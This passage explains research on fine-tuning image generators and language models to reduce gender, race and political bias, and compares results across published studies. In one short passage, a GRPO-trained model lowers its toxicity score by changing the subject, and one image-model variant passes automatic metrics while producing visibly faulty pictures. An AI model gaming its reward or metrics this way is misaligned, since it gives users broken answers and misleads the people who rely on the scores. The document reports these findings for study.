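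Changing the target only requires changing the odds for the labels. The threshold C is used to select training pictures, not to judge whether the finished model is fair enough. Smith and colleagues point out that the method has a target but no standard for how close the model must come to it.

### Keeping the rest of the picture

With this loss alone, the model could satisfy the classifier by producing distorted faces or forgetting about engineers. Shen and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model and have both versions draw the same prompt from the same starting noise. A second loss penalises differences between the two pictures, as measured by CLIP and by DINO, another image-recognition network. A third compares each generated face with the most similar face in a collection of real photographs. The total is

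L = L_align + λ_img × L_img + λ_face × L_face

The weight λ_img depends on whether the picture needs to change. In the gender experiment, it is 8 if the original picture already shows the target group. Otherwise it is 1.6 for the background and 0.32 for the face, so the penalty for altering a face is 25 times weaker when the face is supposed to change.

### Why the exact gradient fails

To reduce a loss, a training program needs the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. This is hard to use here because the picture results from about 20 denoising steps, and the same network performs all of them. Changing a weight alters the noise estimate at every step, and it also alters the input to every later step. The effect on the finished compressed image z_0 is

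dz_0/dθ = −(sum over t of A_t × B_t × dε_t/dθ)

where θ stands for the weights, ε_t is the noise estimate at step t, and A_t is a number fixed by the noise schedule. B_t is the knock-on effect through all the later steps, and it is a product with one factor for each of them. If every factor enlarged its input by half, 19 of them would enlarge it about 2,200 times. The earliest steps then swamp the others, and small differences between pictures cause enormous differences in the gradient. Shen and colleagues tried the exact gradient on the simple task of reproducing one fixed image, and the loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations.

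Their adjusted gradient replaces B_t with the identity (no knock-on effect) and A_t with 1:

adjusted dz_0/dθ = −(sum over t of dε_t/dθ)

The program treats the half-finished picture entering each step as given and computes only how that step's own estimate should change. The result is no longer the true slope of the loss, so following it isn't guaranteed to reduce the loss. It did help in the fixed-image test, and setting A_t to 1 made the training steadier.

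### Results for gender, race and age

The main experiments fine-tuned a LoRA adapter on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing. Each run took about 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Bias is measured as the average difference in frequency between groups for the same prompt, so a gender score of 1 means all pictures for a given prompt show the same sex.

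| What the fine-tuning corrected | Gender bias | Race bias | Bias across eight gender-race groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both together | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A gender score of 0.67 means a typical split of about 84 to 16, and a score of 0.16 means about 58 to 42. The true result is somewhat better than 0.16 suggests, because with 60 pictures per prompt, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 by chance.

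Correcting race alone left gender bias at 0.74, no better than before. The share of pictures showing older people (roughly 40 and over) fell from 20.2% in the original model to 14.7% after the joint correction for gender and race. Some of that drop may be noise, since the share varies widely between occupations, but a developer can't assume that correcting one protected characteristic helps with the others.

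Shen and colleagues then added an age target of 75% young and 25% old. They applied it within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met it by drawing young white women and old Black men. The share of older people averaged 24.8%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across occupations, and the gender and race results stayed the same.

The correction was weaker on prompts that did not follow the training template. On 40 freely worded prompts, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", gender bias fell from 0.60 to 0.32 and race bias only from 0.39 to 0.30. Adding sports, personal descriptions and more elaborate prompts to the training reduced bias in all of those categories, but the model seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

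Few weights have to change. One variant trains only five "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers placed in front of every prompt as if they were words. This reduced gender bias to 0.24, almost the same as the 0.23 from the adapter on the text encoder.

Fine-tuning the denoising network instead gave 0.22, and its pictures were the closest to the originals by the automatic measures. But when the researchers looked at the pictures, they found that some had damaged skin texture and others led the classifier to report one gender when a person would see the other. For this reason, they recommend changing the text side of the model. Every score in that experiment looked good despite these faults, so it is also worth inspecting the pictures directly.

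Even the recommended version seemed to have side effects. In a small sample, one researcher thought that some faces and cartoons looked less natural and that the model seemed worse at drawing Snoop Dogg. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark that re-tested this method and two others, also found uneven improvement across attributes.

### Editing the weights with a formula

Two days on eight processors is a lot of computing for a small developer. The method in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) calculates the new weights directly, in under a minute per edit.

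In older versions of Stable Diffusion, the prompt affects the picture through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent a word, c, by matrices of weights, W, and the products tell the denoising network what to draw. The method looks for a new W that changes the result for some words and preserves it for others:

minimise over W: sum over edited words of |W c_i − v_i|² + sum over preserved words of |W c_j − W_old c_j|²

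This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, so it has an exact solution:

W = (sum of v_i c_iᵀ + sum of W_old c_j c_jᵀ) × (sum of c_i c_iᵀ + sum of c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

To balance "doctor", the program sets the desired result v to the old result for "doctor" plus small amounts of the results for words such as "woman" or "Asian". Nobody knows the right amounts in advance, so the program makes an edit, generates pictures, measures the proportions and adjusts the amounts, repeating until each group is within 5 percentage points of its target. It then moves "doctor" to the preserved list and continues with the remaining professions.

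The preserved list matters because similar words have similar numbers, so an edit to one word also changes the others. In a simplified example, let "doctor" be (1, 0), "teacher" (0.8, 0.6) and "pharmacist" (0.6, 0.8), and let one row of W control how female the person looks, starting at (0, 0). The smallest edit that raises "doctor" to 1 changes the row to (1, 0), which also raises "teacher" to 0.8. If "teacher" is on the preserved list, the row becomes (1, −1.33) instead, and "teacher" stays at 0. But "pharmacist", which is on neither list, falls to −0.47, so pharmacists now look more male.

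*MIST* (2024) criticises the method on these grounds, noting that correcting one profession such as "firefighter" involves a list of 225 professions to preserve, which is hard to compile by hand.

Weight editing performed poorly in independent tests by Shen and colleagues. Gender bias fell only from 0.67 to 0.59, and it was 0.72 after an edit for gender and race together. The 5-point stopping rule applies only to the words and prompts that the program checks during editing, which may partly explain the poor results. The method's speed is an advantage, but a developer would have to test many professions that were not on the list.

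### Correcting the text encoder

*LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) also fine-tunes the text encoder, but avoids running a loss back through the denoising steps. It relies on CLIP, which places texts and pictures in the same space, where distance measures difference in meaning. The text "CEO" is closer to the average picture of a male CEO than to that of a female CEO, while "nurse" is closer to the average picture of a female nurse. Across 80 occupations, generated pictures tended to show a stronger gender bias when the text's distances to the male and female averages differed more.

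Their training moves the neutral text until it is equally similar to each group's average picture. If s_a is the similarity for group a and s̄ is the average over the groups, the main loss is the standard deviation:

ℓ_o = square root of [average over a of (s_a − s̄)²]

ℓ_o is 0.05 when the similarities are 0.30 to men and 0.20 to women, and zero when the two are equal. A second loss does the same for quality by comparing how well the average picture of a male doctor matches "male doctor" with how well the average picture of a female doctor matches "female doctor". A third loss keeps the text from drifting away from all the pictures.

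Han and colleagues prove that equal distances imply equal group proportions, but only under assumptions that include a perfectly trained image model. They also found that the denoising network amplifies any bias left in the text, so in practice equal distances reduce the bias without removing it.

The original encoder guides roughly the first quarter of the denoising and the corrected one guides the rest, because early steps settle the coarse layout and later ones add details such as hair and facial features. Switching earlier introduced stray objects into the pictures, and switching much later had little effect because the person's apparent gender was already fixed.

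The table gives results from Han and colleagues for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on six occupations. The last column is the average difference in how well pictures of men and pictures of women match the prompt.

| Method | Gender bias | Race bias | Quality gap, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.90 |
| Weight editing (Gandikota and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.79 |
| Alignment loss (Shen and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 2.31 |
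| Text-encoder correction (Han and colleagues) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

The last method also needed about a quarter of the training resources of earlier fine-tuning. Its lead on gender bias is about as large as the variation between repeated tests (0.07 to 0.08), so the first two columns don't establish that it beats the alignment loss. The alignment loss improved the proportions, but the gap in the quality column appeared to widen, a problem that a target based only on proportions can't detect.

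The test covered only six occupations, and the method worked less well on 30 freely worded prompts, where gender bias fell from 0.61 to 0.48. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, race bias fell from 0.63 to 0.40, a smaller improvement than on version 1.5. The weights don't contain the whole correction, so anyone who deploys the model must also keep both encoders and the switching rule.

### Min-max training for the worst-served group

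Vérine and colleagues take the quality gap itself as the target. Their min-max training looks for the model whose worst-served group does as well as possible:

minimise over models Q: the largest D(P_a‖Q_a) among the groups a

For diffusion models, they apply this separately at each noise level, since one group may have the larger error when the picture is mostly noise and another when it is nearly finished. At each level, the program keeps a running average of each group's denoising error, weighting the previous average 90% and the newest batch 10%, and trains only on the group with the larger average. Without the averaging, a single unusual batch could make the program switch back and forth between the groups.

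The test used two diffusion models of faces, VP and VE, which add noise in different ways. The last column is the difference between men and women in precision (realism) plus recall (variety).

| Model | Precision, men / women | Recall, men / women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP, original | 95.2 / 97.2 | 91.7 / 87.5 | 2.2 |
| VP, min-max | 96.8 / 96.7 | 86.6 / 86.4 | 0.3 |
| VE, original | 95.9 / 98.0 | 87.8 / 83.4 | 2.3 |
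| VE, min-max | 96.9 / 97.2 | 89.5 / 88.4 | 0.8 |

On the VP model, equality came mostly from making the pictures of men less varied, with their recall falling from 91.7 to 86.6. Women's precision and recall both fell slightly. Both groups ended up with a lower total of precision and recall, although the paper describes the gains as a redistribution of errors between groups. On the VE model, both totals rose, by 2.7 points for men and 4.2 for women. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of overall image quality, got worse for both models. A developer can't know beforehand which outcome to expect, and should publish each group's scores as well as the gap.

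A small gap in the total can also mislead, because opposite differences cancel out in the sum. When the researchers fixed the VE model's output at equal numbers of men and women, min-max training reduced the gap in the total from 1.8 to 0.3, but the gap in precision grew from 0.4 to 2.0 points. After training, men had the advantage in realism and women in variety.

Two simpler methods were less consistent. Reweighting reduced the VP gap to 0.6 but the VE gap only to 2.2. Giving the model the sex of each face during training nearly equalised the two groups' training losses, but the quality gaps grew to 5.2 and 3.5, so equal training losses are not good evidence of equal image quality.

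The results are weaker for language models. Vérine and colleagues used LoRA adapters to fine-tune four small models to write Wikipedia-style biographies, and measured the same gap in precision plus recall.

| Model | Original | Sex stated in the prompt | Reweighting | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 32.7 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 40.4 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.1 |
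| Gemma 3, 4 billion, base | 33.0 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 28.8 | 32.6 | 27.1 | 27.9 |

Min-max training reduced the gap in all four models but left a gap of at least 27 points in each. It was the best method for only two of them, and in three of the four its result was within a point of that of ordinary reweighting, which is simpler. The researchers suggest that their computing budget limited how far fine-tuning could change the language models.

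### Do the methods work on current image models?

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 differ in two relevant ways, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FairFlow*.

The first is flow matching. The model learns to move along a straight line between noise and a picture, instead of estimating the noise to remove. If x_0 and x_1 are the two ends of the line, a point on it and the training loss are

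x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

loss = |v(x_t, t, prompt) − (x_1 − x_0)|²

where v is the direction that the network predicts. Generation still takes many steps, so running a loss back through them remains difficult.

The second is how the prompt enters. The new models have no separate cross-attention layers and instead process words and image patches together, so each influences the other. Weight editing in its original form relies on cross-attention layers, so it can't be applied directly to these models. They still have a text encoder, and Han and colleagues report that their correction also works on a transformer-based version of Stable Diffusion. Chen and colleagues object to fine-tuning large models because of the cost and because each new fairness target needs another training run. They prefer to steer the model's internal activations while it generates.

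Reinforcement learning offers a way round the gradient problem, since it needs only a score for each finished picture. But scoring pictures one at a time gives the model no reason to vary them. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, score a set of k pictures together:

score of a set = sum over groups d of the highest r_d among the k pictures

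Here r_d measures how clearly a picture shows someone from group d. The first clear picture of a group adds a lot to a set's score, but a second adds almost nothing. If a group appears with probability q, the chance that a set of k pictures includes it is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which rises with q at a rate of k(1 − q)^(k−1). For sets of four from a model that draws 90% men, the rate is 2.9 for women and 0.004 for men, so training moves probability towards women until the groups are equal. Scoring single pictures (k = 1) doesn't work because the total score is the same whatever the mix.

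The experiments used 200 occupations that were not in the training set. Three automatic evaluators sorted the pictures into five perceived racial groups. The fairness score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups appear equally often.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP (also used in training) | Vision-language model | FairFace classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
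| Reward for each picture alone | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Reward based on counting groups | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Reward for the set | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Measures of image quality held steady or improved slightly. Two of the evaluators weren't used in training, so the model can't simply have learned to exploit one classifier's errors. But the score pools all 200 occupations, so opposite imbalances can cancel out, and a developer should also check each occupation separately.

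The gains on FLUX.1 were smaller, between 0.07 and 0.19. Weighting each group equally also limits the method to an even mix. A 75/25 mix would need unequal weights, which the experiments did not include.

All of this work concerns diffusion and flow-matching models. Other image generators are autoregressive: they produce a picture token by token, as a language model produces text. The adjusted gradient has no direct equivalent in these models because they have no chain of denoising steps to simplify. Rewarding sets of pictures should work in principle, since reinforcement learning already trains language models in the same way, but this needs testing.

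### Are the categories themselves a problem?

A method that trains a model towards equal numbers of men and women has to classify each generated person as one or the other. In these experiments, software does this from the person's face. Critics object that this builds contested categories into the model, and Shen and colleagues accept much of the criticism in their ethics statement. Their targets leave out non-binary people and people of mixed heritage, and a face classifier may ignore features outside the face or misjudge unusual ones.

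The loss may make this worse because it falls as the classifier becomes more certain, which favors unmistakably male or female faces over androgynous ones. A model could reach a 50/50 split partly by making everyone look more stereotypical. The penalty for drifting from the original picture counteracts this, but it is weakest on the faces that need to change.

The racial categories were also chosen partly for convenience. Shen and colleagues began with the seven racial groups in the FairFace dataset, found that classifiers confused some of them, and merged them into four. One of the four combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. A model that never drew anyone from the Middle East could therefore meet the racial target perfectly, though people of Middle Eastern origin are among those who most need the protection of discrimination law. In the table above, the original model's fairness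 score ranges from 0.29 to 0.49 depending on the classifier used, so even the starting point is uncertain.

One alternative is to represent each group with the image model's own pictures, as Han and colleagues do when they average its pictures of "female doctor". This avoids using an outside classifier during training, but the averages may contain the model's stereotypes about female doctors.

There is a reasonable defence of using categories. The people in the pictures don't exist, so the classifier isn't getting anyone's identity wrong. Harm by depiction depends on what viewers see, and viewers do sort faces into men and women. Onoda and colleagues accordingly write of "perceived" race and gender. Without some categories, nobody could show that the original model drew mostly white men. Because of the objection, though, a developer can defend the claim that half the faces look female to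 the classifier, but not that the model represents all genders equally.

Relying on a face classifier also limits which groups the method can help. A classifier can guess apparent sex, age and ethnicity from a face, with the errors described above. It usually can't tell whether someone is disabled or Muslim, and it has no legitimate way of telling whether someone is gay. Face-based fine-tuning therefore covers at best three of the six grounds in EU discrimination law.

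## How is a language model fine-tuned to treat groups equally?

An image model can show a mix of people across a set of pictures, but a chatbot gives a person who asks for advice only one answer. The usual fairness target for a language model is therefore that its answer stays the same when only the person's sex or ethnicity changes, except where the difference matters. Min-max training, described in the last section, aims for equal quality instead, but it left large gaps in quality between groups when applied to text. Most recent methods use preference training, although there is good evidence that ordinary preference training can make unequal treatment worse.

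### Penalising different answers to the same question

The most direct method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model responds differently to the two halves of a counterfactual pair. Take the prompts "I'm a woman. How do I save for a house?" and "I'm a man. How do I save for a house?" The loss is

L = L_main + λ × (average over positions t of JS(q_t, q′_t))

L_main is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After the same partial answer, q_t and q′_t are the model's probabilities for the next token under the first and second prompt. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities are from their midpoint m = (q + q′)/2:

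JS(q, q′) = ½ × sum of q ln(q/m) + ½ × sum of q′ ln(q′/m)

Suppose both answers begin "You should", and the next word is either "invest" or "budget". If "invest" has a probability of 60% for the man and 40% for the woman, the divergence is 0.02. If the figures are 90% and 10%, it is 0.37. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical, and its maximum is 0.69.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this penalty at Meta on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with λ = 0.1. The model did well on multiple-choice tests but much less well when it wrote freely. For example, it listed tasks such as managing risk when asked about the role of a male change management executive, but added gender expertise and inclusion when the executive was female.

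Small differences at each token add up over a long answer. If the two versions have a 1% chance of diverging at each token, they have a 95% chance of diverging somewhere in 300 tokens. The penalty also counts harmless differences, such as "his doctor" and "her doctor", so a developer can't simply raise λ until the answers match.

A simpler method gives both texts in a pair the same target score. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) applies it to pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English, using the model's own score for the standard tweet as the target for both. After fine-tuning, the gap between dialects shrank for half of the traits the model rated but grew for several positive ones, including intelligence and articulation. An average over all the traits could have hidden these increases.

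### Hiding the group from the model

An older approach, adversarial training, tries to stop the model from using the group at all. A second network guesses the person's group from the first network's output or internal representation, and the first network trains to do its task while making those guesses fail:

L = L_task − λ × L_guess

In 2018, Brian Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell tested adversarial training on a model that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Error rates for men and women became nearly equal, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the same year, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg found that after adversarial training on text, a new model trained to guess the author's group could often still do so, even when the one used in training could not.

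In 2021, Anne Lauscher and colleagues trained adapters on gender-swapped text so that developers could add or remove the bias correction as needed.

Both ideas suited models with one narrow task. A general chatbot often has to take a person's sex into account, for instance when answering a medical question, so it would not work properly if it could not identify the person's sex.

### Training on biased and unbiased answers

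Preference training needs only a judgement about which of two answers is less biased, not a definition of an unbiased answer. For example, a user might write, "Our new site manager is a mother of two. What should I prepare?" One answer covers safety certificates and site access, while the other warns about absences. The first becomes the preferred answer, y_w, and the second becomes the rejected answer, y_l.

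Direct preference optimisation trains on such pairs with a loss that *BiasGuard* (2025) writes as

L = −ln σ( β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π_ref(y) is the probability given by a frozen copy of the original model, and β controls how strongly the loss penalizes differences from that copy. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

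The model never writes anything during this training, so it learns only from the answers someone has collected. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and uses a reward model to score them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

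If four answers get rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 for lack of bias, their values of A are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the last answer more likely even if all four are somewhat biased. An older method, PPO, uses another network to estimate the expected reward, and that estimate can be unreliable.

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) compared the three methods on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and no earlier preference training. The study used about 21,000 prompts and a small reward model trained on other language models' judgements of which sentences were most biased. The BBQ column covers questions that the text doesn't answer, such as which of two people committed a crime, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

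| Phi-2 | Toxicity of text about social groups (lower is better) | Correct on ambiguous BBQ questions | Correct on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.029 | 27.5% | 38.4% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.022 | 28.2% | 39.4% |
| PPO | 0.027 | 30.0% | 39.3% |
| GRPO | 0.014 | 31.2% | 39.4% |

GRPO roughly halved toxicity without lowering the TruthfulQA score. This is encouraging because fairness training often reduces accuracy, as Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in their review *Bias in Large Language Models*. However, one multiple-choice test can't rule out losses on other tasks.

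The BBQ result is much weaker than it looks. Each question has three options, so random guessing would score 33%, and all four models in the table did worse than that. Sampling eight answers per prompt instead of four raised the score to 37.8%, but the reward model was trained partly on sentences from BBQ, so the test was not fully independent. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, every method lowered the BBQ score.

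A model can also achieve low toxicity by changing the subject. When given a post calling the president a jihadist, the GRPO model replied that it had a friend who used to be in the US Army. Reddy and colleagues count this as resisting a harmful premise, which may be right, but a customer would probably consider it a malfunction.

### Reward models have biases of their own

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to give answers that its reward model scores highly, so the language model can pick up the reward model's biases. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* that adding a statement such as "I am a woman." to otherwise identical answers changed which ones the reward models preferred.

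Demir and colleagues measured a related bias in Skywork, an open reward model. They gave it the same answer to two versions of a question that differed only in the person's race or sex. Skywork scored the answer higher for the white person in 69.0% of the race comparisons and for the man in 73.8% of the sex comparisons.

Most of that advantage is harmless in GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a white user gets an extra 0.24 points, the average they are compared against also rises by 0.24, so the extra points cancel out. But Skywork also gives an answer a smaller bonus when the user in the prompt belongs to the group the answer was written for, about 0.15 points for sex and 0.09 for race. This bonus doesn't cancel out, so training rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group, even where the group is irrelevant.

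When Demir and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary GRPO, its answers scored higher for general quality, but it ended with the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. It also got worse on all four criteria for free text: whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone stayed the same for each group, and whether the answer avoided needless remarks about race or sex.

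One remedy is to build fairness into the reward model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train it with the objective

minimise over reward models, maximise over λ ≥ 0: L_pref + λ × C

L_pref measures how badly the reward model predicts people's preferences, and C measures how far it breaks a fairness constraint. The program raises λ, the weight on C, while the constraint is broken, so the developer sets how much unfairness to tolerate instead of guessing a penalty. Under this version of demographic parity, the reward model's average confidence in the answer that people preferred must be about the same for every group.

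On US census data about employment, this constraint cut the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007. Accuracy was 88.9% with the constraint and 87.7% without it, a difference within the margin of error. The paper also reports less bias in several language models and proves that, under its assumptions, a fairer reward leads to a fairer model.

However, the constraint only makes the reward model match human raters' preferences equally well for each group. If the raters consistently preferred condescending answers to women, the model could reproduce that preference and still satisfy the constraint.

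### Putting fairness into the reward

Another remedy does not change the reward model but changes how training uses its scores. Simply averaging each answer's scores under both prompts, after swapping words such as "she" and "he", can favor an answer whose two scores differ widely. For example, an answer with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6 and beats one with scores of 5 and 5. In Demir and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on averaged scores added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender.

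Their best method compares groups of answers under the same prompt. Let x be the woman's prompt and x′ the man's, y and y′ the answers to them, and τ the word swap. The program adjusts the rewards so as to reduce

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where E is an average over sampled answers. Suppose that, under the woman's prompt, the answers written for women average 6 points and the answers written for men, reworded for a woman, average 7. The first term is then ½ × (6 − 7)² = 0.5, and training pushes the two sets of answers together. Any fixed bonus that Skywork gives to one prompt cancels out, because both averages in each bracket use the same prompt.

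This method had the highest scores for free text and kept nearly all the improvement in general quality. But it only slowed the growth of bias, and none of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning, when it was also much less helpful. Three language models scored the free text, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only fair.

The dataset behind these experiments is also useful because it allows for pairs that need different answers. Of its 2,582 pairs, 1,737 should get equivalent answers, such as cooking instructions for a Black or a white user. Another 379 should get different answers, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Either approach is acceptable for the remaining 466.

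Demir and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture, applying the fairness term only to pairs that needed equivalent answers. This model still used group information where it was relevant. But it was right less often than the ordinary GRPO model on the questions in Wang and colleagues' difference-awareness study that call for a distinction, and its DiscrimEval gap was as large as the GRPO model's. This version would be of little help to a company fine-tuning a model for lending, since DiscrimEval tests decisions like those about loans.

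### Subtracting a bias from the weights

Unlearning tries to remove a bias directly. The developer first makes the model worse on purpose, by fine-tuning a copy on biased text, and then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction:

v = θ_biased − θ_original

θ_new = θ_original − α × v

θ stands for all the weights, and α sets how much of the change to subtract. If a weight of 0.50 rises to 0.58 in the biased copy, subtracting the full change gives 0.42.

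Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced this technique, called task arithmetic, in 2022. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change in its weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The technique takes little compute and needs no examples of good answers.

Toxic comments are easier to isolate than stereotypes. A model trained on sexist posts also learns about slang, short sentences and women as a topic, so subtracting what it learned removes some of that too. A developer can reduce the problem by fine-tuning another copy on neutral posts about women and subtracting only the difference between the two copies.

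A deeper objection to making a model forget about groups is that it may need to recognize race to avoid racial bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that alignment increases implicit bias by reducing a model's awareness of race. If a model doesn't recognize that a question concerns race, it may not apply its training against racism. Unlearning could make this worse if it removes the concept of race along with the prejudice.

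### What do OpenAI and Anthropic measure?

ChatGPT can store a user's name, which often suggests a sex or an ethnic background. In 2024, OpenAI took real user requests and compared ChatGPT's answers under different names. It used a second language model to find differences and assess whether they reflected a harmful stereotype, so that employees didn't have to read the conversations.

The overall quality of the answers didn't differ by the user's name. Where the answers did differ, OpenAI classed less than 1% of the differences as harmful stereotypes. Story writing was among the weaker areas, and the main character's gender tended to match the user's. Users with female names also got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often.

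OpenAI found that reinforcement learning reduced harmful stereotypes, which seems to contradict the results from Meta, but the two studies used different starting models and measures. Demir and colleagues deliberately began with a model fine-tuned on conversations that never mentioned people, so it had little bias to reduce. OpenAI counted only harmful stereotypes. Demir and colleagues object that this measure applies one standard to every task and doesn't specify when a difference is justified. Answering women in simpler language might not count as a harmful stereotype, but it would fail a test that requires the model to assume men and women have equal ability.

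System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's tests, have relied more on BBQ. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported scores on it in 2025. A good card gives results for both ambiguous questions and questions that the text answers, because a model that always says it can't tell would get a perfect score on the ambiguous ones despite failing all the others.

BBQ is now too easy to reveal much about a model's bias. GPT-4, released in 2023, already got 98% of the ambiguous questions right. In the Meta experiments, models trained with ordinary GRPO looked no more biased on BBQ than the corrected models, although their free text had become worse on every criterion. A high BBQ score in a system card therefore gives an employer little assurance that a CV screener built on the same model treats groups equally.

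### Political even-handedness

Developers now treat political balance as a separate fairness target. It differs from the targets above because the groups are political viewpoints, and political opinion is not one of the six grounds in the EU directives. It matters commercially in the United States, where the federal purchasing rule requires neutrality.

Anthropic published a test in November 2025 that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democratic position on healthcare, and its partner for an essay defending the Republican one. A language model then judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and engaged. It also checks for acknowledgement of opposing views and for refusals. The scores for even-handedness were:

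| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The judge was one of Anthropic's own models, and the small differences among the top results mean little. Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit certain character traits, including a reluctance to push users towards a political view.

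OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, using about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from a liberal, neutral or conservative standpoint. The test checks answers for five faults, such as presenting only one side or stating a political opinion as the model's own. By this measure, GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than OpenAI's earlier models. Emotionally charged prompts, especially liberal ones, drew the most biased answers. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, though most conversations aren't about politics.

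Both tests resemble counterfactual pairs, but a viewpoint can't be swapped as cleanly as a name. If the evidence favours one side of a factual dispute, equally confident essays for both sides would mislead some readers. Equal effort is a reasonable target when users request arguments, but a poor one when they ask what is true. The developers have released newer models since these tests, so the scores are best read as examples of the method.

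### Stereotypes that survive in indirect tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, asked whether fine-tuning removes stereotypes or only stops models from stating them. They borrowed a method from psychology, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and faces into paired categories. Many people who reject racism are still quicker when they press the same key for negative words and for Black faces or names.

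A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or labels after each. The score is

bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no overall association. In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were humanities and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it gave all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", so the score was 1.

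The full study used more than 33,000 prompts to test eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models showed significant bias on 19 of the 21, although all eight had been through preference training and GPT-4 appeared almost unbiased on three standard tests. None of the models refused the word task.

In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to choose Ben for the management workshop. It also tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. The models refused to make about 20% of these decisions, but in the rest they favoured the advantaged group more often than would be expected by chance.

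In the earlier preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's odds of making a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high when its score on the word test was 1 as when it was 0. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its answers on the word test may have influenced its decisions.

Critics can also object that the task forces the model to choose. Sorting "engineering" under "boy" may show that a model has learned a stereotype, not that the stereotype would affect its decisions, and Bai and colleagues accept that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise stereotypes. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a commentary on the preprint, adds that researchers have no agreed way to choose prompts for such tests, so it is fairly easy to find a large effect. Its simple explanation for the result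 is that fine-tuning changes the answers to prompts like those in the fine-tuning data, but the old preferences largely return on other prompts.

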